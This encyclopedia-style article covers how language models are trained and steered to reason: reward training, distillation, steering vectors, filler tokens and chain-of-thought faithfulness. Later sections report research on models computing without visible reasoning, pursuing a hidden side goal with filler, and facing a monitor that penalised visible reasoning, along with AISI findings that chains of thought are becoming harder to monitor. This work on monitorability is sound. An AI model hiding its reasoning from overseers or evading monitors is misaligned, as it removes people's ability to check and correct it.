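# Steering and reward training for reasoning in language models, and whether the reasoning is genuine

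## How models are made to reason, and three meanings of "genuine"

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing a probability for each possible continuation of a passage. It can produce an essay, a computer program or a proof by drawing one continuation after another. Since 2022 researchers have found several ways to make these models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which brings large gains in mathematics, programming and science. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. The steps read like a person's working on paper, but people disagree about whether they play the same role, partly because those who ask whether the reasoning is "genuine" often mean different things.

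### How a transformer produces text

The units of text are tokens: short words, parts of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that convert each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic in compact form. Each token has a running vector h, the residual stream, and every layer adds two terms to it:

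new h = old h + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward term works on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from that distribution, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, which are set during training, stay fixed while the model is in use.

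The model adds the new token to the text and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this loop as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where Sₖ is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare it to a person working on a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and between resets the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, since nothing else survives the reset. Similarly, a model can do only as much computation in one round as its layers allow, so a longer calculation has to pass through the written tokens.

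The analogy leaves out that in each round the model also rebuilds (or, in practice, keeps in a cache) the activations for all the earlier tokens, which can hold partial results that the words do not spell out. This may explain why even filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can improve performance on certain tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats this finding as indirect evidence that the extra tokens support computation.

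### Prompting, reward training and distillation

Prompting is the oldest method and changes no weights. In 2022 Wei and colleagues got models to write out intermediate steps by placing a few worked examples before the question, and Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect with just the line "Let's think step by step". Models trained on a lot of worked mathematics tend to continue such prompts with worked steps.

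OpenAI trained o1 differently, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from examples to copy. It announced the model on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed little about the algorithm and hid the raw chains of thought from users. It hoped to monitor these chains for signs of manipulation, and acknowledged that this assumed they were faithful and legible. It has since deprecated o1.

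The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full training method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, an automatic check scored the final answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights. After 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew much longer and used the word "wait" noticeably more often.

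The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek therefore began by training on several thousand examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly lowered performance. Some of the fluency that makes R1's reasoning look like a person's thinking therefore comes from this training.

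Distillation skips the trial and error. DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families to predict that text, token by token. The distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the same exam. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen base model of that size, the model scored 47.0%. Imitation evidently worked better for a small model, although a model trained this way learns to write "wait" by copying R1's text.

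### What the reward changes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or reward training for short, rests on a simple update. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a simplified form of DeepSeek's rule. The model writes G responses y₁ … y_G to a question q, and a checker gives each a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average:

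Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

The weights then move in the direction

(1/G) × Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

Here π(yᵢ | q) is the probability the model assigns to response yᵢ, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | q) is the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, whose answer is 408, and four sampled responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean reward is 0.5.

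| Sample | Written steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; add | 408 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; add | 418 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 17 × 24 is about 400 | 400 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; add | 408 | 1 | +0.5 |

Sample 4 contains two errors that cancel out, and it is reinforced as much as the flawless sample 1. Sample 2 has both products right but slips in the last addition, and it gets the same penalty as a rough guess. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the advantage applies equally to every token, including the false "350". The reward does not depend on the steps. DeepSeek did add a format reward, but it only checked that the reasoning was between the tags. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps with a second model, but gave up because steps were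 hard to define and to judge automatically, and the scoring model could be exploited.

DeepSeek's full rule also limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model, and divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example that deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become +1 and −1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when a question is very easy or very hard, the rewards barely vary, and dividing by a small number inflates the update. If one response in 16 is right, its advantage is 0.94 without the division and about 3.9 with it. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division.

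When all the responses to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal from the reward. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this as a central difficulty with hard questions, and notes that the many refinements since DeepSeek's paper still rely mainly on the final outcome. So at any one point in training, the method can only amplify successes that the model already produces occasionally. Over thousands of updates, the set of such successes may change.

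Wen and colleagues prove that reward training still favours correct chains of reasoning on average, provided that a correct chain is more likely than an incorrect one to end in the right answer. Let α and β be those two probabilities, and let p be the share of chains that are correct. With a large group, the expected advantage (before any division) is (1 − p)(α − β) for a correct chain and −p(α − β) for an incorrect one. If p = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these come to +0.36 and −0.24. The proof is short and depends almost entirely on the assumption that α exceeds β. That assumption is plausible for long calculations, where errors rarely cancel out, but less so for yes-or-no questions, where a bad argument reaches the right answer half the time.

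### Steering vectors

Reward training and distillation alter the weights. Steering leaves them alone and edits the activations while the model is running. In the standard form, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) sets out, the experimenter adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream at a chosen layer, scaled by a strength α (unrelated to the probability above):

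h → h + αv

The usual way to find v is to collect activations from texts that show some behaviour and from texts that do not, then subtract the second average from the first. For example, a toy model's residual stream might have two numbers instead of thousands. Two texts with backtracking, where the model abandons an approach and tries another, give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2). Two texts without backtracking give (1, 0) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 1). The steering vector is the difference, v = (3, 1). If the model is now at h = (2, 2), adding v with α = 1 moves it to (5, 3), near the backtracking mean. Using α = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 2.5), and α = −1 moves it in the opposite direction, to (−1, 1).

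The toy example is an easy case for the method because each backtracking text differs from its partner by exactly (3, 1), so the average difference fits every pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows the same pattern of two well-separated clusters and labels it a favourable scenario. When the differences between pairs point in many directions, their average may describe none of them well.

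Real texts rarely come in matched pairs, either. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the sentences in 500 chains of thought by type, such as backtracking. For each type, they averaged the activations over the labelled stretches, starting from the token just before each stretch to capture the transition, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. In the toy example this would halve v to (1.5, 0.5) and leave its direction unchanged. They computed a candidate vector at every layer, then used gradients to estimate where adding it would most change the next-token predictions. They ignored the earliest layers, whose vectors mostly reflected particular tokens. For one eight-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 12.

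### Probes, forced answers and ablations

Three measuring tools recur in this literature. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose, using only the activations from the opening part of its chain of thought. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not whether the model uses it.

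Forced answering interrupts the chain of thought and makes the model answer immediately. *Drop the Act* (2026) does this after every step and defines the commitment point as the first step at which the forced answer is correct. Everything after that point counts as performative reasoning, meaning deliberation that continues when the answer is already available. This definition can place the commitment point too early, because a blind guess on a four-option question is correct a quarter of the time and the formula does not require the answer to stay correct at later steps.

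In an ablation, the experimenter removes or alters part of the text or the activations and checks whether the result changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants an error in a written step and lets the model continue. If the error carries through to the final answer, the answer depended on that step. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either ignored the step or corrected the error.

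### What "genuine" can mean

One question is whether training and steering create a new ability or bring out something the base model could already do. *DeepSeek-R1* leans towards the second view. It says that base models have substantial potential for reasoning, and that DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data already included a large volume of reasoning text, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from reasoning models, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. After reward training, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The ability therefore can't have come from o1, but the model had still learned from a great deal of human mathematics. The base model also matters a lot, since an earlier model of the same size gained almost nothing from such training.

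The answer may also differ between methods. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that reward-trained and distilled models learn fundamentally different things. Much of the argument depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, because a base model given enough attempts can sometimes match the reward-trained model made from it.

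A separate question is whether the written steps cause the answer. They can, because each token is an input to the computation of every later token. But a model can also compute its answer while processing the question, then write a justification that doesn't affect it.

The remaining question is whether the steps describe the computation that took place. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with an example from outside language models. The Catalan numbers run 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and each number after the first comes from a formula that combines all the earlier ones. A program that reads 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and returns 42 needs every number on that list, but the list doesn't show the formula. The program could even store each number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the ten before each calculation. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the stored numbers at face value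 would misread them.

The three answers can differ for a single arithmetic problem. Imagine that a base model, asked for 17 × 24, gives a wrong number. With a steering vector taken from its own activations, it writes "17 × 20 = 340", then "7 × 4 is 28, carry the 2, so 17 × 4 = 68", and arrives at 408. Its weights have not changed, so it probably had the skill already. If an experimenter changes 340 to 350 and the answer becomes 418, the written product affected the answer. But the model may have recalled 17 × 4 = 68 from memory, without doing the carrying it described. A report can also be true but contribute nothing to the answer, as when a model recalls the capital of France in one pass and writes "I know this by heart" before "Paris".

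Published tests do not always distinguish whether the written steps help cause the answer from whether they report everything that influenced it. In a common design, the experimenter puts a hint in the prompt, and the model follows the hint without mentioning it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites such results among the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful. These results show that the report left something out, but the steps could still have carried the hint's influence to the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) relays a similar objection from Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many tests require every cause to be stated and so confuse causal involvement with a complete narrative.

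Soundness is a separate property, and knowing that an argument is sound doesn't answer any of these questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* gives the example of a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check and use that explanation even though the model didn't use it to reach the diagnosis. Wen and colleagues' theorem is about soundness. It gives a reason to expect reward training to produce more valid arguments, but it doesn't address whether the model uses those arguments to reach its answers.

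## What extra tokens let a model compute, with or without meaning

Whether a model needs its written steps depends on how much it can compute without them, which can be partly answered mathematically. In a single pass through L layers, a model can perform at most about L sequential steps, each depending on the one before, regardless of the question's length. A longer question only adds vectors that the model updates in parallel.

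Writing a token lifts this limit because the intermediate result re-enters at the bottom layer and can pass through all L layers again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. The longest possible chain of sequential steps therefore grows in proportion to the number of written tokens, T.

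### Five balls in a row

Suppose five numbered balls lie in a row and a list of instructions rearranges them. Each instruction lists the balls' old positions in their new order. So (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) swaps the first two balls, and (2, 3, 4, 5, 1) moves the first ball to the end.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| (2, 1, 3, 4, 5) | 2 1 3 4 5 |
| (2, 3, 4, 5, 1) | 1 3 4 5 2 |
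| (1, 2, 4, 3, 5) | 1 3 5 4 2 |
| (3, 2, 1, 4, 5) | 5 3 1 4 2 |

A model that writes down the row of balls after each instruction has an easy task, because the next row depends only on the current row and one instruction. It repeats the same small computation however long the list is. A model that must answer immediately has to combine the whole list of instructions in a single pass. This is harder than adding up numbers, which the model can gather together in any order, because the order of the instructions affects the result.

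Merging neighbouring instructions is still a shortcut. The first two merge into (1, 3, 4, 5, 2) and the last two into (4, 2, 1, 3, 5), and merging those gives (5, 3, 1, 4, 2), the correct final row. Each round halves the list, so four instructions take two rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows with the list, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the intermediate rows written out, the models solved the task well. To test whether the rows helped only by giving the model more to learn from, they also trained models to predict the correct intermediate rows without reading them back. These models did not solve the task well, so the gain came mainly from feeding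 the rows back in.

### The theorems and their assumptions

The formal results compare a single pass to a circuit. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when each gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ circuits have only two-input gates, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Following a list of instructions for rearranging five balls is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as theorists widely believe, then TC⁰ circuits can't handle lists of every length.

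In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering, given an input of length n.

| Written steps | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with memory of about log n |
| About n | Every problem a finite-state machine can solve, including the five balls |
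| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem where it would help. Their results allow the model's numerical precision to grow slowly with the length of the text. The positive results also require an idealised architecture in which attention averages evenly over the tokens it selects, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not to itself, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. The upper limits do not require these three conditions.

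Li and colleagues instead fix the precision, as real hardware does. A single pass is then limited to an even smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits lack the majority gate. But with T written steps, a model can carry out any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate at each step.

The same limit applies to school mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. They proved that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can directly answer such problems at every length. But a transformer of constant size can write out the full solution in ordinary mathematical notation, using five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. In their experiments, models that answered directly mostly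 scored below 60%. Models trained on written solutions learned the tasks and also handled inputs longer than those in training.

The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

These theorems, however, show only that suitable weights exist and leave open whether training finds them. They also concern inputs that grow without limit. A model with 94 layers can do many rounds of merging, so the theory doesn't imply that it needs written steps for 17 × 24, or for most exam questions. The theory does support the claim that if a problem is serial enough and long enough, a model that reliably solves it has to pass intermediate results through its text. Even then, the text need not mean what it appears to mean. In Levy and colleagues' example, a Catalan program stored every number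 with ten added, and such a program would satisfy the theorems equally well.

### Dots add width but no depth

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, add computation without adding meaningful content. The activations at the dots can hold partial results and pass them on to the answer, but these results never return to the bottom layer, because the next token is another dot whatever the model has computed. A hundred dots therefore add a hundred positions that work in parallel, each with the same L updates. They could not replace the written rows in the ball problem, because the merging would take as many rounds as before.

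Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens stays inside TC⁰. They suspected that the tokens might still help with problems in that class, and tested this on the 3SUM task. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3, which both end in zero. The task suits parallel work because each dot can add up one pair, and the next layer can check for a third string that cancels the sum.

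A four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters could learn the task with or without dots when there were six strings. When there were twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, which is close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many steps.

The model had to be shown this method. Half of its training examples had the pair sums written out, and it could then do the same procedure over the dots without writing the sums. After training on dots alone, accuracy on lists of fourteen strings stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, it also didn't help to train on written solutions in which each step depended on the previous one. Human explanations mostly have this serial form, so ordinary text seemed unlikely to teach models to use filler. Consistent with this, two commercial models of the time, Claude 2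 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered directly.

Dots also failed to help in Wei and colleagues' original chain-of-thought experiments. Li and colleagues had offered a simpler explanation for that result, which is that dots do not reset the depth. This is correct for serial problems, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the 3SUM result shows that dots can help without resetting the depth.

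### Filler tokens in large models

Large models can now use filler without any training for it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had had reinforcement learning for chains of thought. They put dots, numbers in order or the alphabet between the question and the answer, and included five worked examples in the same format. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of task.

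| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | Chain of unknowns with random numbers | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

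On the first task, scrambled sequences gave scores about ten points lower than orderly ones. With very long filler, the gains shrank and then turned into losses. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition, so size alone doesn't produce the effect. Filler placed before the question gave no gain. This makes sense if the model uses the filler tokens to work on the question, because a token can only attend to what comes before it.

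To see what information the dots held, Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector from the middle of the network by the final output matrix, as if the model had to produce a token at that point. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, the first appeared over the early dots and the second over later ones. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the total did not, meaning the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

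A number could be readable from the activations over the dots without affecting the answer, so the experimenters copied those activations from one question's run into another's. In the one-fact task, the two questions shared the number to be added but differed in the fact. With 100 dots, the first question's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11 among the second run's possible outputs, and it became the output in 13% of cases. In the two-fact task, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all of them. This is good evidence that the answer depends on particular values held over particular dots. The modest rate of complete swaps suggests that the answer also depends on other sources, such as the question itself.

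The order in which intermediate values appear also fits the theory. On the equations, the values appeared over the dots in the same order that they form across the layers when the model answers immediately. With written steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. Dots seem to spread a single pass over more tokens without turning it into a step-by-step derivation, although this comparison covers one task and relies on averaged plots.

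Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 most prominent tokens over the dots and had another language model, the judge, guess what the first model was working on. The better of two judges guessed correctly 82% to 94% of the time on questions the first model had answered correctly. Without a judge, the values were among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases. The judge relied partly on context such as fragments of element names. Without those, its accuracy on DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums fell from 82% to 36%. The method also suits these tasks unusually well, because each intermediate value is a number or a name that the vocabulary can express.

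### When filler fails, and when a gain is not reasoning

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) define invisible reasoning as consequential computation that leaves no interpretable trace in the output. They look for three signs of it: filler improves accuracy, the improvement depends on the type of filler, and the most helpful filler differs between models. They tested 17 types of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names and random tokens, on four-digit multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code.

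With Qwen3-235B, filler made of random numbers or digits of pi lowered accuracy at multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. Every type of filler helped with counting variables. None helped with nested arithmetic, which the model rarely got right even without filler.

The larger Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right with ten examples and no filler. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while animal names, fruits and colours reduced it to almost zero. With these last fillers, the model abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs, so the drop is little evidence of how well it can multiply. Researchers who reported only accuracy could easily have misinterpreted the drop.

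Baherwani and colleagues tested thirteen models using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on nested arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on arithmetic, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6, is probably misleading. That model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction not to, and the experimenters discarded those answers, which may have left mostly easier questions. They could prevent Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by filling in the start of its answer. Its arithmetic score with filler was 57.0% with this control and 67.4% without it.

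Even a properly measured gain may not come from hidden reasoning about the question. In one experiment, Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers with no worked examples, and counting filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. The improvement remained when the experimenters blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the question. Computation at those tokens could not have used the question, so some other effect must be responsible, perhaps the shift in positions or in how attention spreads over the text. This weakens the first sign on the list. The other two show that the tokens' content influences the model, but the content could merely be disrupting or cueing it. Transplants like those Brauer and colleagues ran are much stronger evidence, and they cover different models and tasks.

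Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler can help a model pursue a second, hidden goal. They told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on the odd products from 33.5% to 44.5% and did not reduce its accuracy on the others. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model could have met this condition by checking the last digit of each factor. Filler brought no significant gain on harder conditions, such as a particular remainder after division by 3. With filler, Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on odd products, but its ordinary multiplication got much worse.

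Training did not strengthen the ability to benefit from filler. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-235B with filler in its prompts, the model strongly favoured colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet for multiplication after about 30 steps, but the fillers gave no lasting advantage at test time. Supervised training on examples did not help either.

In another experiment, the model had to solve two problems in a row and lost reward if a monitor found material about the second problem in its reasoning about the first. The model never learned to hide such material there. It wrote empty text in place of reasoning about the first problem and still got 96.5% of the second problems right. Removing that text lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy.

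### Harder problems without written working

Those experiments give models extra tokens. A simpler measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without any written working. The newest models have advanced quickly on this measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, tracks it because people who oversee models often rely on reading their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

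凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on these results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

The jump is consistent with the theorems, which leave room for deeper models and better parallel methods. Forty minutes of human work also doesn't correspond to a particular number of serial steps, because a model may recall a result that a student has to derive. But the jump does change what one can infer from a chain of thought. Models can solve a growing set of problems without writing anything, so the steps they write for those problems may be unnecessary. A test that found written steps essential for a 2024 model may give a different result for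 a current one.

### Whether producing such steps is reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that what these models do counts as reasoning, which some philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt. They take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that this can be purely behavioural. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, builds on its own text and corrects its mistakes, so in their view the imitation is itself a form of reasoning. They accept that it is brittle and lacks understanding, but argue that people also follow rules of thumb they don't fully understand, and that few people reason like Aristotle or Newton.

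Kempt and Lavie mainly criticize the "stochastic parrot" metaphor, which Bender and colleagues (2021) used to describe language models as recombining words without grasping their meaning. Kempt and Lavie think the metaphor suited earlier models but argue that it fails for reasoning models because a parrot, unlike such models, gains no information from its own utterances.

Kempt and Lavie also answer two other objections. In their summary, Felin and Holweg (2024) distinguish computation, which relates inputs to outputs, from causal reasoning, in which people apply theories to the world and can rule out what is impossible. On this view, a model trained on text has no such theories, so it makes mistakes when two situations look alike but work differently. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical proof that re-creating human-like cognition computationally is intractable, even under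 idealised conditions. Kempt and Lavie reply that models succeed at self-correction, which suggests they have more capacity than these arguments imply.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. The five-ball experiments show that small transformers can gain information from their own text, since they solved the task only when they read their own intermediate rows. Felin and Holweg's account implies that models will keep failing on problems whose surface features suggest the wrong causal structure, which can be tested with matched pairs of problems. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is harder to test, because a model could solve difficult problems in a way quite unlike a human's. If two people agree on every result but one of them insists that reasoning requires understanding, they disagree about a definition, and no measurement of accuracy or activations will resolve that.

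The filler results complicate Kempt and Lavie's position. They cite Pfau and colleagues as evidence that reasoning models tend to invent shortcuts unintelligible to humans, but that study trained a very small model on worked demonstrations and reported no benefit in the commercial models of its day. The later work on DeepSeek V3 is better evidence for their claim. But a model that adds the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon with a row of dots in place of written steps meets their definition of reasoning, because it solves the problem by its own capacity. It does this without imitating anyone thinking aloud, and such imitation was supposed to explain how these models reason.

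## Steering vectors taken from a model's own activations

Most chat models write out intermediate steps when the prompt asks for them. If the ability is already in the weights, adding the right vector to the activations should produce the same steps without the request. Researchers have tried this with simple averages and, more recently, with more selective methods. The vectors often make the model write steps or change how it writes them, but it is harder to tell whether the model also reasons better.

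### Choosing a direction, a layer and a strength

Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, took about 300 questions from standard benchmarks and gave each one to the model twice, once with an instruction to think step by step and once with an instruction to answer immediately. Their vector is the difference between the average activations of the two runs, averaged over all the questions. Both runs use the same question, so its subject matter largely cancels out. The difference still combines several things, because a step-by-step response is also longer, has more formatting and uses more words like "therefore".

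Venhoff and colleagues contrasted labelled sentences within a chain of thought, which narrows the target to one behaviour. The choice of token positions matters because once a model has written "Wait", its activations reflect that word as well as whatever led to it. An average taken slightly earlier is more likely to capture the cause. Experimenters can also train a vector with a reward instead of subtracting averages.

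Experimenters usually steer at a middle or somewhat later layer, avoiding the earliest layers and the last ones, which mostly prepare the next token. Zhang and Viteri tried many combinations of layer and strength. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, they chose layer 16 and a strength of 20 when they added the vector once, while the model read the prompt. When they added it at every generated token, they used layer 13 and a strength of 1, because repeated additions can easily steer the model too far.

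Steering strengths in different papers are not comparable, because they multiply vectors of different lengths. Venhoff and colleagues rescale each vector to the length of an average activation. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scales its vector to length 1 and multiplies it by −100, so steering subtracts the vector. That study chose its strength on held-out problems and then tested it on 500 others. Using separate test problems matters because scores vary by chance, so the best of fifty settings will probably show an improvement even if the vector is useless.

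### Producing steps without asking for them

Llama 3 8B averaged 71.5% over four benchmarks with Zhang and Viteri's vector and 69.8% with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Mistral 7B averaged 51.2% or 51.4% with the vector, depending on how they added it, and 50.1% with the prompt. They did not report scores for the models with a random vector, or with neither the vector nor the prompt. The missing scores are a serious gap because instruction-tuned models often write out steps for school mathematics without being prompted to.

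In the paper's own example, steering changed one step in a solution that Mistral already worked out in steps. Four schools each send a girls' team and a boys' team to a tournament, and each team has five players and a coach. Without steering, Mistral correctly calculated six people per team, then multiplied by four schools and answered 24. With steering, it began the same way but added each school's two teams together before multiplying by four, and got the correct answer, 48.

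The difference between two averages contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to split activations into separate parts. It converts an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = φ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here φ is a simple function that sets many entries to zero, and training determines the matrices W and the offsets b. The training objective penalises both the error in rebuilding h and the use of many non-zero entries. Each entry of z is a feature, with its own direction in the activation space. Suppose h = (3, 3) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The network could rebuild h from 3 of each of the first two directions, a total of 6, or from about 4.2 of the diagonal alone. Training favours the diagonal because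 its penalty is smaller. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, used such features to start a chain of thought. On 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they compared each feature's activity at the first generated token under a step-by-step prompt and a direct-answer prompt. They took the features that differed most, tried increasing each separately, and kept those that helped. This left one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model. They then asked new questions with the direct-answer prompt and increased the chosen features only at the first generated token.

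The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
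| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

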